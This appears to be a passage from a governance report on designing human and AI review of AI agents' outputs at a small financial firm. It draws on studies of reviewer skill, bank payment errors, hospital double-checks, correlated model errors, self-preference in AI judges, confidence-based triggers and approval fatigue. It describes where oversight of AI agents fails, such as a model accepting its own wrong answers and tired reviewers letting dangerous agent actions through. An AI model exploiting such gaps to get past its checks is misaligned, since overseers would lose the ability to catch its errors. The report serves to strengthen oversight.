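Knowledge of the work seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI. In the programming experiment, the six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The beginners were no less confident than the others. The example firm should therefore prefer a wire reviewer who knows payments to one who is good with AI tools.

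Mitchell and colleagues note, however, that experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field. They give the example of an experienced developer working in an unfamiliar programming language. Similarly, the finance manager may be excellent at reviewing wire transfers and still miss a mistake in a reply about retirement accounts.

The programmers also improved with practice, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after the researchers had shown them their results. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised more of the defects in the second. "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," one participant said. The feedback may have helped, but every participant received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice alone. Confidence barely changed, even among people who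 had just learned that they had missed something.

A warning works best if it points to a particular fault. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic check fail, because a comment explained what had gone wrong. In the lending experiment, people who saw a general warning that relying on the AI might lead to discrimination followed it no less than people followed the fair version. The confidence scores in the accounting software are more specific than that warning but less specific than the comments, and they seem to help mainly people who know what to do about a low score. An "AI can make mistakes" banner on every draft is most like the general warning, so a firm should expect little from it.

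Warnings on some items can also make reviewers less careful about the rest. If the wire agent flags unusual amounts, the finance manager may look less closely at wires with ordinary amounts, including one going to the wrong account.

Reviewers should probably reach their own answer before they see the AI's, because seeing it first may anchor them. The finance manager could read the customer's message and write down the amount and the account before opening the agent's instruction. If the two differ, either she or the agent has made a mistake. This is feasible for 15 wires a day, but doing it for 400 replies would mean writing most of them from scratch, which would leave the firm little reason to have an agent.

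Even for wires, this method may lead people to cling to a wrong first answer. In the lending experiment, everyone stated their preferences before seeing any advice, and those preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it. The researchers did not vary the order, so they can't say whether stating a preference first made people more stubborn. The risk is smaller for wires because both answers can be compared with what the customer wrote.

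People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked AI work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, which can be sensible for a trivial task, but others noticed only afterwards. Tired or overloaded reviewers presumably do even worse.

### Whether review is mostly ceremonial

Some researchers doubt that human review, as firms usually practise it, achieves much. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave work to an AI gradually lose the skills they need to check it. A junior associate who no longer writes to customers, for example, may become worse at noticing a bad letter. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable machine leaves its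 operator less prepared for the moment it fails. Mitchell and colleagues draw on other people's studies and report no experiment of their own.

The experiments partly support this view. Programmers who knew that the automatic check was incomplete still left 61% of the hidden defects in place, usually with high confidence. Bankers followed biased advice as readily as fair advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability". They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

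Participants removed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, all of which would have remained without review. The advanced programmers removed more than half of theirs. Bankers with the final say did not lower the average quality of advice, and senior accountants stepped in where the software's confidence was lowest. The programmers made some extra effort to check in 65 of 71 attempts, so their review was not merely ceremonial. When they failed, it was most often because they checked the wrong thing. A firm can address this by telling reviewers which mistakes its agent tends to make.

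Much of the disagreement is about how well these results apply to ordinary work, where errors are rarer. In the programming experiment, the agent made a mistake in four of every six tasks, and in the last test of Magentic-UI half the answers were wrong. The wire agent might get one request in 200 wrong. A finance manager who has approved 199 good wires has good reason to expect the next to be good too. Yang and colleagues cite 2022 research by Dell'Acqua, which found that recruiters screened applicants less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. A better agent could therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, although fewer errors might still reach customers.

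Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The share of outputs still wrong after review then falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. The firm is better off because the agent makes fewer errors, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. It might then be right to spend less on reviewing routine replies and more on reviewing the few outputs that could do serious harm.

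Reviewers may also take more care in real work than in an experiment. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes". A finance manager about to release $50,000 of a customer's money has more reason to concentrate. It is hard to know which effect is stronger, but the evidence favours treating a skilled reviewer as a filter that removes some errors. It gives little support for having a junior employee approve a long queue of drafts without knowing what to look for.

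### Checking one's own delegated work

Most of the participants who checked an AI agent's work were not independent reviewers, so their results are limited evidence about separation of duties.

| Study | Who did the checking | Had they delegated the work themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Yes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Technology employees | Yes |
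| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second and third studies | Technology employees | No, but the researchers asked them to imagine that they had |
| Choi and Xie, field study | Accountants | Broadly yes, since they used AI in their own work |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Bankers and human-resources staff | No; they made the decision with an AI's advice |
| Yang and colleagues | Bankers | No; the researchers built the model |

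The programmers were in a similar position to the analyst who checks drafts from his or her own agent. The bankers in Germany were closer to independent reviewers, because they had no part in building the model. But they were revising advice, not looking for a planted defect, so the difference between their results and the programmers' can't be attributed to independence.

None of these studies gave the same errors to both kinds of reviewer, so they don't show whether the example firm catches more mistakes by moving the build review from the analyst to the senior associate. If the senior associate knows less than the analyst about the agent's weak spots, the firm can partly make up for this by having the analyst list the known ones before the review begins, as long as the senior associate also tests for others.

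## What a second checker adds

If one reviewer misses too many of an agent's mistakes, a firm can add a second. How much this helps depends mainly on how many of the missed mistakes the second reviewer notices.

Suppose the example firm's reply agent makes eight mistakes a day and the junior associate catches 40% of them. The other 4.8 reach customers. The firm then asks a colleague to read the replies the associate has passed.

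| Second reviewer | Mistakes a day that reach customers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Catches 40% of what the first missed | 2.9 |
| Catches 15% of what the first missed | 4.1 |

If the agent makes N errors, the first reviewer catches a share c of them, and the second catches a share s of the remainder, the number left is:

N × (1 − c) × (1 − s)

The value of s can differ from the second reviewer's ordinary catch rate. Suppose the colleague, working alone, would also catch 40% of the eight mistakes, or 3.2 a day. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, about 1.9 of those 3.2 are mistakes the junior associate missed. If both tend to notice the same mistakes, that number may be only 0.7, even though the colleague is equally skilled.

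Reviewers are likely to miss some of the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, only one in 12 programmers fixed a particular defect, so a second programmer would probably have missed it too.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, although three employees had reviewed and approved the transaction.

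Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, a law firm's summary, explains that Citibank had to enter the payment in its loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. That entry triggered the interest payments, and staff were supposed to direct the principal, the sum originally lent, to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank.

According to the trial court's findings, this meant entering the internal account in three fields. The first employee filled in only the "principal" field. The second employee checked the entry and the third gave final approval, both also believing that one field was enough. The email asking for final approval said that the principal was set to go to the internal account. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the three expected that because the interest was supposed to leave.

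For this error, s was zero. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. But someone who knew nothing about the three fields could have caught the mistake by comparing the intended payment of $7.8 million with the roughly $900 million about to leave the bank.

Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. The trial court let them keep it in 2021, but an appeals court ruled for Citibank the next year. The outcome depended on who was entitled to the money, not on the quality of the review.

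### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A third employee caught the error an hour and a half after processing, the bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

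The Financial Times based its report on an internal account and two people familiar with the event, so it is less detailed than the court record in the Revlon case. It reported that the first employee entered the amount on a rarely used backup screen, where the field was pre-filled with zeros. That may explain the original mistake, but not why the checker accepted the amount. Unlike the Revlon error, this one took no special knowledge to spot, so the checker was probably inattentive or couldn't see the figure clearly.

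Fortune (2025) reports that the third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. This employee was looking at the payment's effect, while the first two had dealt with the payment itself. That is a good reason for the example firm to keep its reconciliation with the bank, even when two people have approved a wire. Catching the problem after ninety minutes was soon enough for a credit inside Citigroup, but might be too late for a wire to another bank.

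*Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Citigroup said the transaction was too large to have gone through anyway. If so, an automatic control would have protected the bank from its largest possible loss, but the same control might have missed a credit of $2,800 instead of $280.

Both cases became news because the checks failed. Banks rarely announce the wrong payments that a second checker stopped, so reported cases can show how double-checking fails but not how often it fails.

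### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence on frequency, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found little compelling evidence that the practice reduces errors. They rated only three as good. Several others were small or relied on staff to report their own mistakes.

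The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two of them checked and 2.98 when one did. That is 29% fewer errors, or one avoided for roughly every 1,160 doses. The true effect is uncertain because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors declined on every ward during the trial, including the one that never changed its procedure.

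A simulation with 43 pairs of nurses came closer to a direct test, because the researchers planted the errors. With single checking, 9% noticed a wrong dose, compared with 33% with double-checking. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. However, the double-checking group gave insulin and the single-checking group gave a sedative, so extra care with insulin may explain some of the difference.

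At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Under its policy, the second nurse had to check without hearing the first nurse's answer, but this happened for only 36 doses. For 3,296 others, one nurse told the other at least part of what to expect, which researchers call priming. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one.

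Nurses at the same hospital sometimes asked for a second check when the policy did not require one. Among the doses that did not require a second check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. The nurses chose which doses to check, so other differences may explain the gap. But a nurse who asks for help because something looks odd gives the second nurse a reason to concentrate that a routine request does not.

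These results don't show how well truly independent checks work, because the Sydney nurses almost never did one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It still recommends independent checks, provided that hospitals use them selectively. This advice is compatible with the evidence, but nobody has yet shown how large the benefit is.

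The results also concern honest mistakes, whereas laboratory tests of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must agree to a decision, have more often studied corruption. In one German experiment with a bribery game, pairs who decided jointly behaved more corruptly than individuals. The two players shared the bribe and could discuss it, so the experiment provides little evidence about an approver who gains nothing from a theft. It does suggest that firms should avoid choosing two approvers who would both profit from the same decision, such as two salespeople on the same commission.

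### How a shared duty can reduce effort

The calculation at the start assumed that the junior associate would still catch 40% of mistakes after the colleague began reading the replies. But the associate might read less carefully, knowing that the colleague will read the replies too.

An associate has a rational reason to check less carefully when a colleague also reviews the replies. When the associate works alone, each additional mistake they catch spares a customer. If a colleague would catch 40% of the mistakes the associate misses, catching ten more spares only six customers on average. An associate with other work may well decide to spend the time on that instead. Blame is also shared, because each reviewer can say that the other passed the same reply.

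If both reviewers become less careful, the firm can lose the whole benefit of adding the second. Two reviewers who each catch 22.5% of mistakes, with unrelated misses, let through 4.8 of the eight mistakes, the same as one reviewer who catches 40%. If each catches less than 22.5%, the firm pays for two reviewers who together miss more than that one reviewer would.

Koyama and colleagues cite earlier research that names this diffusion of responsibility as a weakness of double-checking in hospitals. The check can also become automatic, and a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. The researchers in the simulation directly observed some of this deference. At the example firm, the junior associate might hesitate to question a reply that the head of operations had passed. Two makers who review each other's builds have a similar reason to be polite.

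Studies of people who monitor automated systems also found little benefit from a second person. In a 2001 flight-simulator study, two-pilot crews overlooked faults in the automation about as often as single pilots did. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, people checked an automated system less when they believed a partner was also monitoring it. Neither task resembles reading customer letters, so the effect could be much larger or smaller at a broker-dealer.

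Ordinary working conditions also weaken a second check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten double-checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the risk is low. Most of these would also apply to a finance department at the end of a quarter.

The firm could give each reviewer a separate duty. The junior associate could check the fees and dates in each reply, and the colleague could check that it answers the customer's question. Neither could then rely on the other to catch a mistake, and each would have less to look for. But each type of mistake would again have only one reviewer. Splitting the duties is probably worthwhile for routine replies, but for a large wire the firm may still want two people to check the amount.

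### What makes a second check independent

Two people can belong to different departments and still perform what amounts to one check. At Citibank, all three employees relied on the same mistaken understanding of the software. In Sydney, the first nurse usually told the second what to find. A second check is more independent if the reviewer:

- starts from the original request, without the first reviewer's notes
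- reaches an answer before seeing the first reviewer's
- uses a different source of information or a different method
- can reject the work without having to justify the delay to the first reviewer.

Suppose a customer asks to move $500 to a savings account, but the finance manager approves a wire for ten times that amount and emails the head of compliance: "$5,000 to the customer's savings account, all checked, please confirm." The head of compliance will probably expect to see $5,000 and miss the error. If she received only the customer's message and had to enter the amount herself, she might enter $500. The software could then compare the two entries and hold the wire if they differed.

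Repeating the whole check for every wire would take another hour a day. Checking different information can be much quicker. For example, the head of compliance could compare the day's total at the bank with the total that customers requested. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed both Citi errors, but it would not reveal a correct amount sent to the wrong account, or two mistakes that cancelled each other out.

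A signature log doesn't show whether a second check was independent. A log would have looked nearly complete for the Sydney nurses, who double-checked nearly all the required doses. To test for independence, the firm has to watch how people do the checks or compare what each reviewer catches.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

The firm might prefer an AI model as the second checker, because a model could read all 400 replies a day without getting bored or distracted. The model's value still depends on s, and therefore on whether it misses the same errors as the agent that wrote the reply.

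Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that hundreds of AI models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys the two most accurate models may therefore find that they make many of the same mistakes.

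Similar results have appeared in other fields. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to differ more.

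*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The other models outvoted it on questions where they gave the same wrong answer.

These studies tested how models answer questions, not how they review others' work. But a model that would give a particular wrong answer itself is likely to accept it from another model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

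### A second copy of the same model

The cheapest AI checker is another copy of the model that runs the agent. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Verification Mirage* with six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others'. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general, the odds that it would accept a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

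Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer did not help much. It repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. This method can help human reviewers because they can draw on knowledge that the draft's author lacked, whereas a copy of the model has only the same training.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside models ranked them. Hiding who wrote the answers made almost no difference, so the models seem to favour the kind of answer they produce.

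A firm that uses the same model to do the work and review it should at least start a new conversation for the review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their own code as more correct when they judged it in the conversation where they had written it.

At the example firm, a second copy would also work in much the same environment as the agent. If someone has mistyped a fee in a document that both read, the copy will confirm the agent's mistake. The firm's records would then show two checks under two logins, even though both relied on the same wrong fee.

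### A different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The study used 30 pieces of work in Korean produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including program code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Another session of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the work first and missed 94 of the 150 errors.

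| Second review by | Errors found by the two reviews together | Share of the 94 missed errors that the second review found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 again | 64 of 150 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, from a different company | 85 of 150 | 31% |

The last column is s, calculated from Song's totals. As a second checker, the different model was more than three times as useful by this measure. Its misses were still related to the first model's. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all 150 errors, so if the misses were unrelated, it should have found about 40 of the 94 errors the first model missed, but it found 29.

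Part of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the small remaining gap could be due to chance. The table also uses one of the most favourable combinations of Song's repeated runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%. The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Song used a program to match findings to planted errors and did not check the matches by hand. The paper supports trying a different model, but its exact figures are too uncertain to plan around.

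A cheap model from another company may add little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight model in the experiment, found 20% to 24% of the errors in an average review, compared with 27% for a fresh session of Claude. The type of work also seemed to matter. The same model did best on code, but on tutorials, which are more like customer letters, every set-up with a different model scored higher than every set-up with the same model.

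False alarms are another drawback. More than 70% of GPT-5.4's findings matched none of the planted errors, though some may have been real faults that Song had not planted. If the second model raises 40 alarms a day and 30 are false, the junior associate has to investigate all 40 and may soon start dismissing them unread.

A second model will usually help the firm more if a person looks into disagreements than if the models vote. In the Colombian test, the majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one model was right on the other 14.1%, so a rule that sent every disagreement to a lawyer would have flagged those questions. It would also have flagged many that the majority had answered correctly, and few firms could afford 15 models and a lawyer for routine replies.

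### Rule-based checks

A rule-based check is ordinary software that compares specific facts. It could confirm that every fee in a reply matches the approved list, that a wire goes to a verified account, or that no identical wire went out that morning. It gives the same result each time, and a fluent but wrong explanation cannot change that result.

Suppose three of the reply agent's eight daily mistakes are wrong fees. A rule that catches all three leaves five for the junior associate. If the associate catches 40% of those, three still reach customers, which is almost as good as adding a skilled colleague whose misses are unrelated to the associate's. The benefit is smaller if the associate was already good at spotting wrong fees. The rule doesn't catch the other five mistakes, which might include a rude sentence or a reply to the wrong question.

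Rules also fail when they rely on wrong facts. If the approved list contains the mistyped fee, the rule will enforce that fee in every letter. The list should therefore be separate from the document the agent reads, and someone other than the analyst should maintain it.

AI checkers seem to work better when they check one specific detail without seeing the proposed answer. Jin and colleagues had a model identify one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A fresh copy then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and the result decided whether the proposed answer stood. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that re-solved the problem independently. For a wire, a firm might similarly ask a model only "What amount did the customer request?" and have software compare its answer with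 the instruction. The model could still misread an ambiguous message in the same way as the agent.

An AI or rule-based checker does not protect against theft if the analyst can edit it or switch it off, so someone who cannot edit the wire agent should administer the checker.

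## Choosing what a person must approve

The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, but each firm has to work out its own. The example firm can start by listing every kind of reply its agents write and every action they take. For each, it asks how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would notice it.

Harm is usually the easiest of these to judge. A wire to the wrong account could cost a customer their savings, while a reply with the wrong office hours might send them on a wasted trip.

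Whether an action can be reversed depends on whether its effect has left the firm's control. Software often saves its state so that it can return to that point after a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not undo what an agent has already done in other systems, and that a restored agent may send the same payment again. Many systems block duplicates by giving each request an identifier, but an agent that rewrites the request may give it a different identifier. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs studied. That is weak evidence about payments, because an AI model did the annotation and most of the tasks involved answering questions. For the example firm, undoing a mistake means getting the money back from another bank, or reaching the customer before they act on a wrong reply.

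Human approval matters more when the customer is unlikely to notice a mistake. A customer who gets an answer to the wrong question will write back, but one who is given a plausible but wrong fee may never find out. Approval adds little, however, if the approver can't see the mistake either.

| Treatment | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Serious harm that nobody could undo and an approver could easily miss | Changing a customer's bank details because an email asks for it |
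| Approval beforehand | Serious or irreversible harm that an approver can detect | A wire to a verified account |
| Sampling afterwards | Modest harm that the firm can correct but the customer may not notice | A reply explaining how a fee works |
| Automatic checks alone | Little harm, or software can check every fact that matters | An acknowledgement with fixed wording |

Automatic checks should also run on everything the firm samples or approves. If one reply falls into two classes, it gets the stricter treatment.

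### Triggers for the example firm

A trigger has to be specific enough that two employees would apply it in the same way. "High-risk payments" is too vague, but "wires above $25,000" is not. The firm could begin with this list, in which the amounts and periods are only illustrations:

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| Any wire to a verified account | The finance manager approves it |
| Wires for one customer that total more than $25,000 in five days | The head of compliance also enters the amount and account from the customer's message |
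| A new payee or changed bank details | The agent may not prepare the wire; an employee first calls the customer on a number already on file |
| A second wire for the same amount to the same account within five days | The software holds it until an employee has asked the customer |
| A reply that recommends or promotes a product | A registered principal approves it before it goes out |
| A reply to a complaint, or one about an instruction, money or securities | The junior associate reads it first, on a principal's behalf |
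| A reply that quotes a fee or date | The software compares it with an approved list and holds any mismatch |
| Any other reply | It goes out, and the associate reads a random sample |

Some of these are mandatory. Rule 2210 requires a principal to approve some communications before use, and Rule 3110 requires the firm to review communications for complaints and matters involving money.

The $25,000 trigger applies to a customer's total over five days because a thief who knew of a limit on single payments could avoid it by sending two wires of $24,000. The duplicate trigger compares the amount and account, not the request's identifier, for the reason Wang and colleagues give.

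The triggers must run in software that the analyst cannot edit. They must also run outside the agent, because an agent that has misread a message as a routine question could also wrongly report that no trigger applies. Ordinary software can easily check amounts and payees, but deciding whether a reply recommends a product takes judgement. The firm could search replies for product names and have a second AI model flag anything that sounds like advice. Some recommendations will still get through, so the associate should record whether each sampled reply ought to have been held.

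The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Control 2.12* similarly calls for review of all high-risk actions and statistical sampling of routine ones. But it also tells firms to assume that a customer-facing agent produces retail communications, so a principal would have to review every reply. That is stricter than Rule 2210, and few small firms would have the staff to do it.

### How many items reviewers can read

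If a reviewer needs three minutes to compare a reply with the customer's message and account, reviewing 400 replies a day takes 20 hours. A reviewer with six usable hours a day can review 120, so the firm would need three and a third reviewers. That is nearly the whole operations team, including the analyst, who should not review the agent's output.

With n reviewers working six hours each and V replies a day, the minutes available for each reply are:

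360 × n ÷ V

| Reviewers | Time per reply at 400 a day | Time per reply at 800 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 2 | 1 minute 48 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 4 | 3 minutes 36 seconds | 1 minute 48 seconds |

An agent can double its output overnight, while hiring and training another reviewer may take months. Volume could also rise if customers start using their own agents to write to the firm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents from different organisations to interact more, and they list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure.

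Reviewers under pressure may not spread their time evenly, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

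The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the example firm's reviewers behaved the same way, they would read about as many replies carefully as before and approve the rest with little scrutiny.

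The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and follow-up fixes did not become more common. This is some evidence that reducing human review did no immediate harm, perhaps because AI review compensated. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Their study also covers only one company, and a broker-dealer might not find out about a wrong letter as easily as a software company finds out about broken code. They advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of what people no longer read.

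Suppose 30 of the example firm's 400 replies hit a trigger and take five minutes each to review because they are harder. The associate also reads a tenth of the other 370, at three minutes each. The triggered replies take 150 minutes and the sample takes 111, for a total of 4 hours 21 minutes. One person can do this and still have time for a reply that needs a phone call. The finance manager's 15 wires take another hour.

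### What a random sample can establish

The formula for a clean run of release tests also applies to a random sample of live replies. If the associate reads n replies and finds no errors, the highest error rate p that the firm cannot rule out at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 replies, p is about 4.9%, or nearly 20 wrong replies a day out of 400. Dividing three by the number of replies in the sample approximates p.

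This calculation assumes that the associate catches every error in the sample. If the associate catches only a share c of them, the formula becomes (1 − cp)ⁿ = 0.05, and the possible error rate is higher.

| Replies read with no error found | Highest likely error rate if the associate catches every error | Highest likely error rate if the associate catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
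| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 777 (37 a day for 21 days) | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A firm can combine a month of samples only if the agent stayed the same throughout. If someone changed its instructions on the 15th, the count starts again.

The number of replies in the sample matters, not their share of the total. *Control 2.12* suggests sampling 10% for agents that only a team uses. For an agent that writes 20 replies a day, that is two a day, so reaching 60 would take 30 working days. A firm whose volume doubles does not have to double its sample. The example firm would have 60 triggered replies instead of 30, but could still read just 37 others. The associate's day would rise to 6 hours 51 minutes, and a colleague could cover the extra 51 minutes. Reading all 800 replies would take 40 hours.

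Sampling suits routine replies because finding one error lets the firm correct others. If the associate finds a wrong fee on Tuesday morning, the firm can search Monday's replies for the same fee, write to those customers and fix the source. The firm needs to read the sample promptly, because a correction is of little use to a customer who has already acted on the mistake. Software should pick the replies at random, since an employee may avoid the long ones.

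Checking a sample of wires after release is a poor substitute for approving each one beforehand. If the finance manager checked one wire in ten, she would miss any given bad wire nine times out of ten, and when she did catch one, it might be too late to recover the money. Sampling estimates how often mistakes happen, but a firm that sends 15 wires a day needs to stop each bad one. A thief needs only one wire to get through, and a thief who knew the sampling rate would expect good odds.

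Sampling approved wires can still be useful as a check on the finance manager's work, provided that she approves every wire first.

### The agent's confidence as a trigger

A firm could also ask the agent to state its confidence in each reply and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case, the system read a patient's records, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and gave its confidence as a percentage. The researchers treated answers below a confidence threshold as sent to a human reviewer and accepted the rest.

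If the firm accepts a share c of answers without review, a share a of those are right, and a share h of the reviewed ones end up right, the overall share of right answers is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to reach 76% accuracy at 95% confidence. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. At 400 replies a day, reviewers would have to read 38 more replies with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5, which would take almost two hours.

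Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. A firm that chooses a model by its accuracy may therefore save less reviewer time than it expects.

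But nobody reviewed these cases in the experiment, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They also calculated the lowest share at which each system would still qualify, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. Suppose the agent was already right in 60% of the reviewed cases and the reviewer caught 40% of the errors without spoiling any right answers. Then 76% would end up right, which is enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

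The exact gap between the two systems is also uncertain, because a system that gives few distinct confidence levels allows few possible thresholds and may overshoot the reliability target. Both systems overshot it, with estimated reliability of 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 achieved higher reliability with less review, so overshooting does not account for its advantage. But the cases were medical, and a firm would have to measure how well confidence predicts whether its own replies are correct.

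A target of 76% would be far too low for wires, and an agent that has copied the wrong amount may be fully confident in it. The example firm should therefore add low-confidence replies to the associate's queue, but never treat high confidence as a reason to release a wire without approval.

### Reviewer fatigue

People who answer too many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, two AI companies, both identify it as a core vulnerability of approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and computer files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had approved actions automatically, some because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts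 in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often approval fails, since they leave out sessions that nobody reported.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, independent researcher Turan (2026) argues that asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking them to approve only some. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review.

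The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of judging an action correctly is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's chance falls by two percentage points with each review beyond C until it reaches 20%, which happens at the 65th review if C is 25. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
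|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

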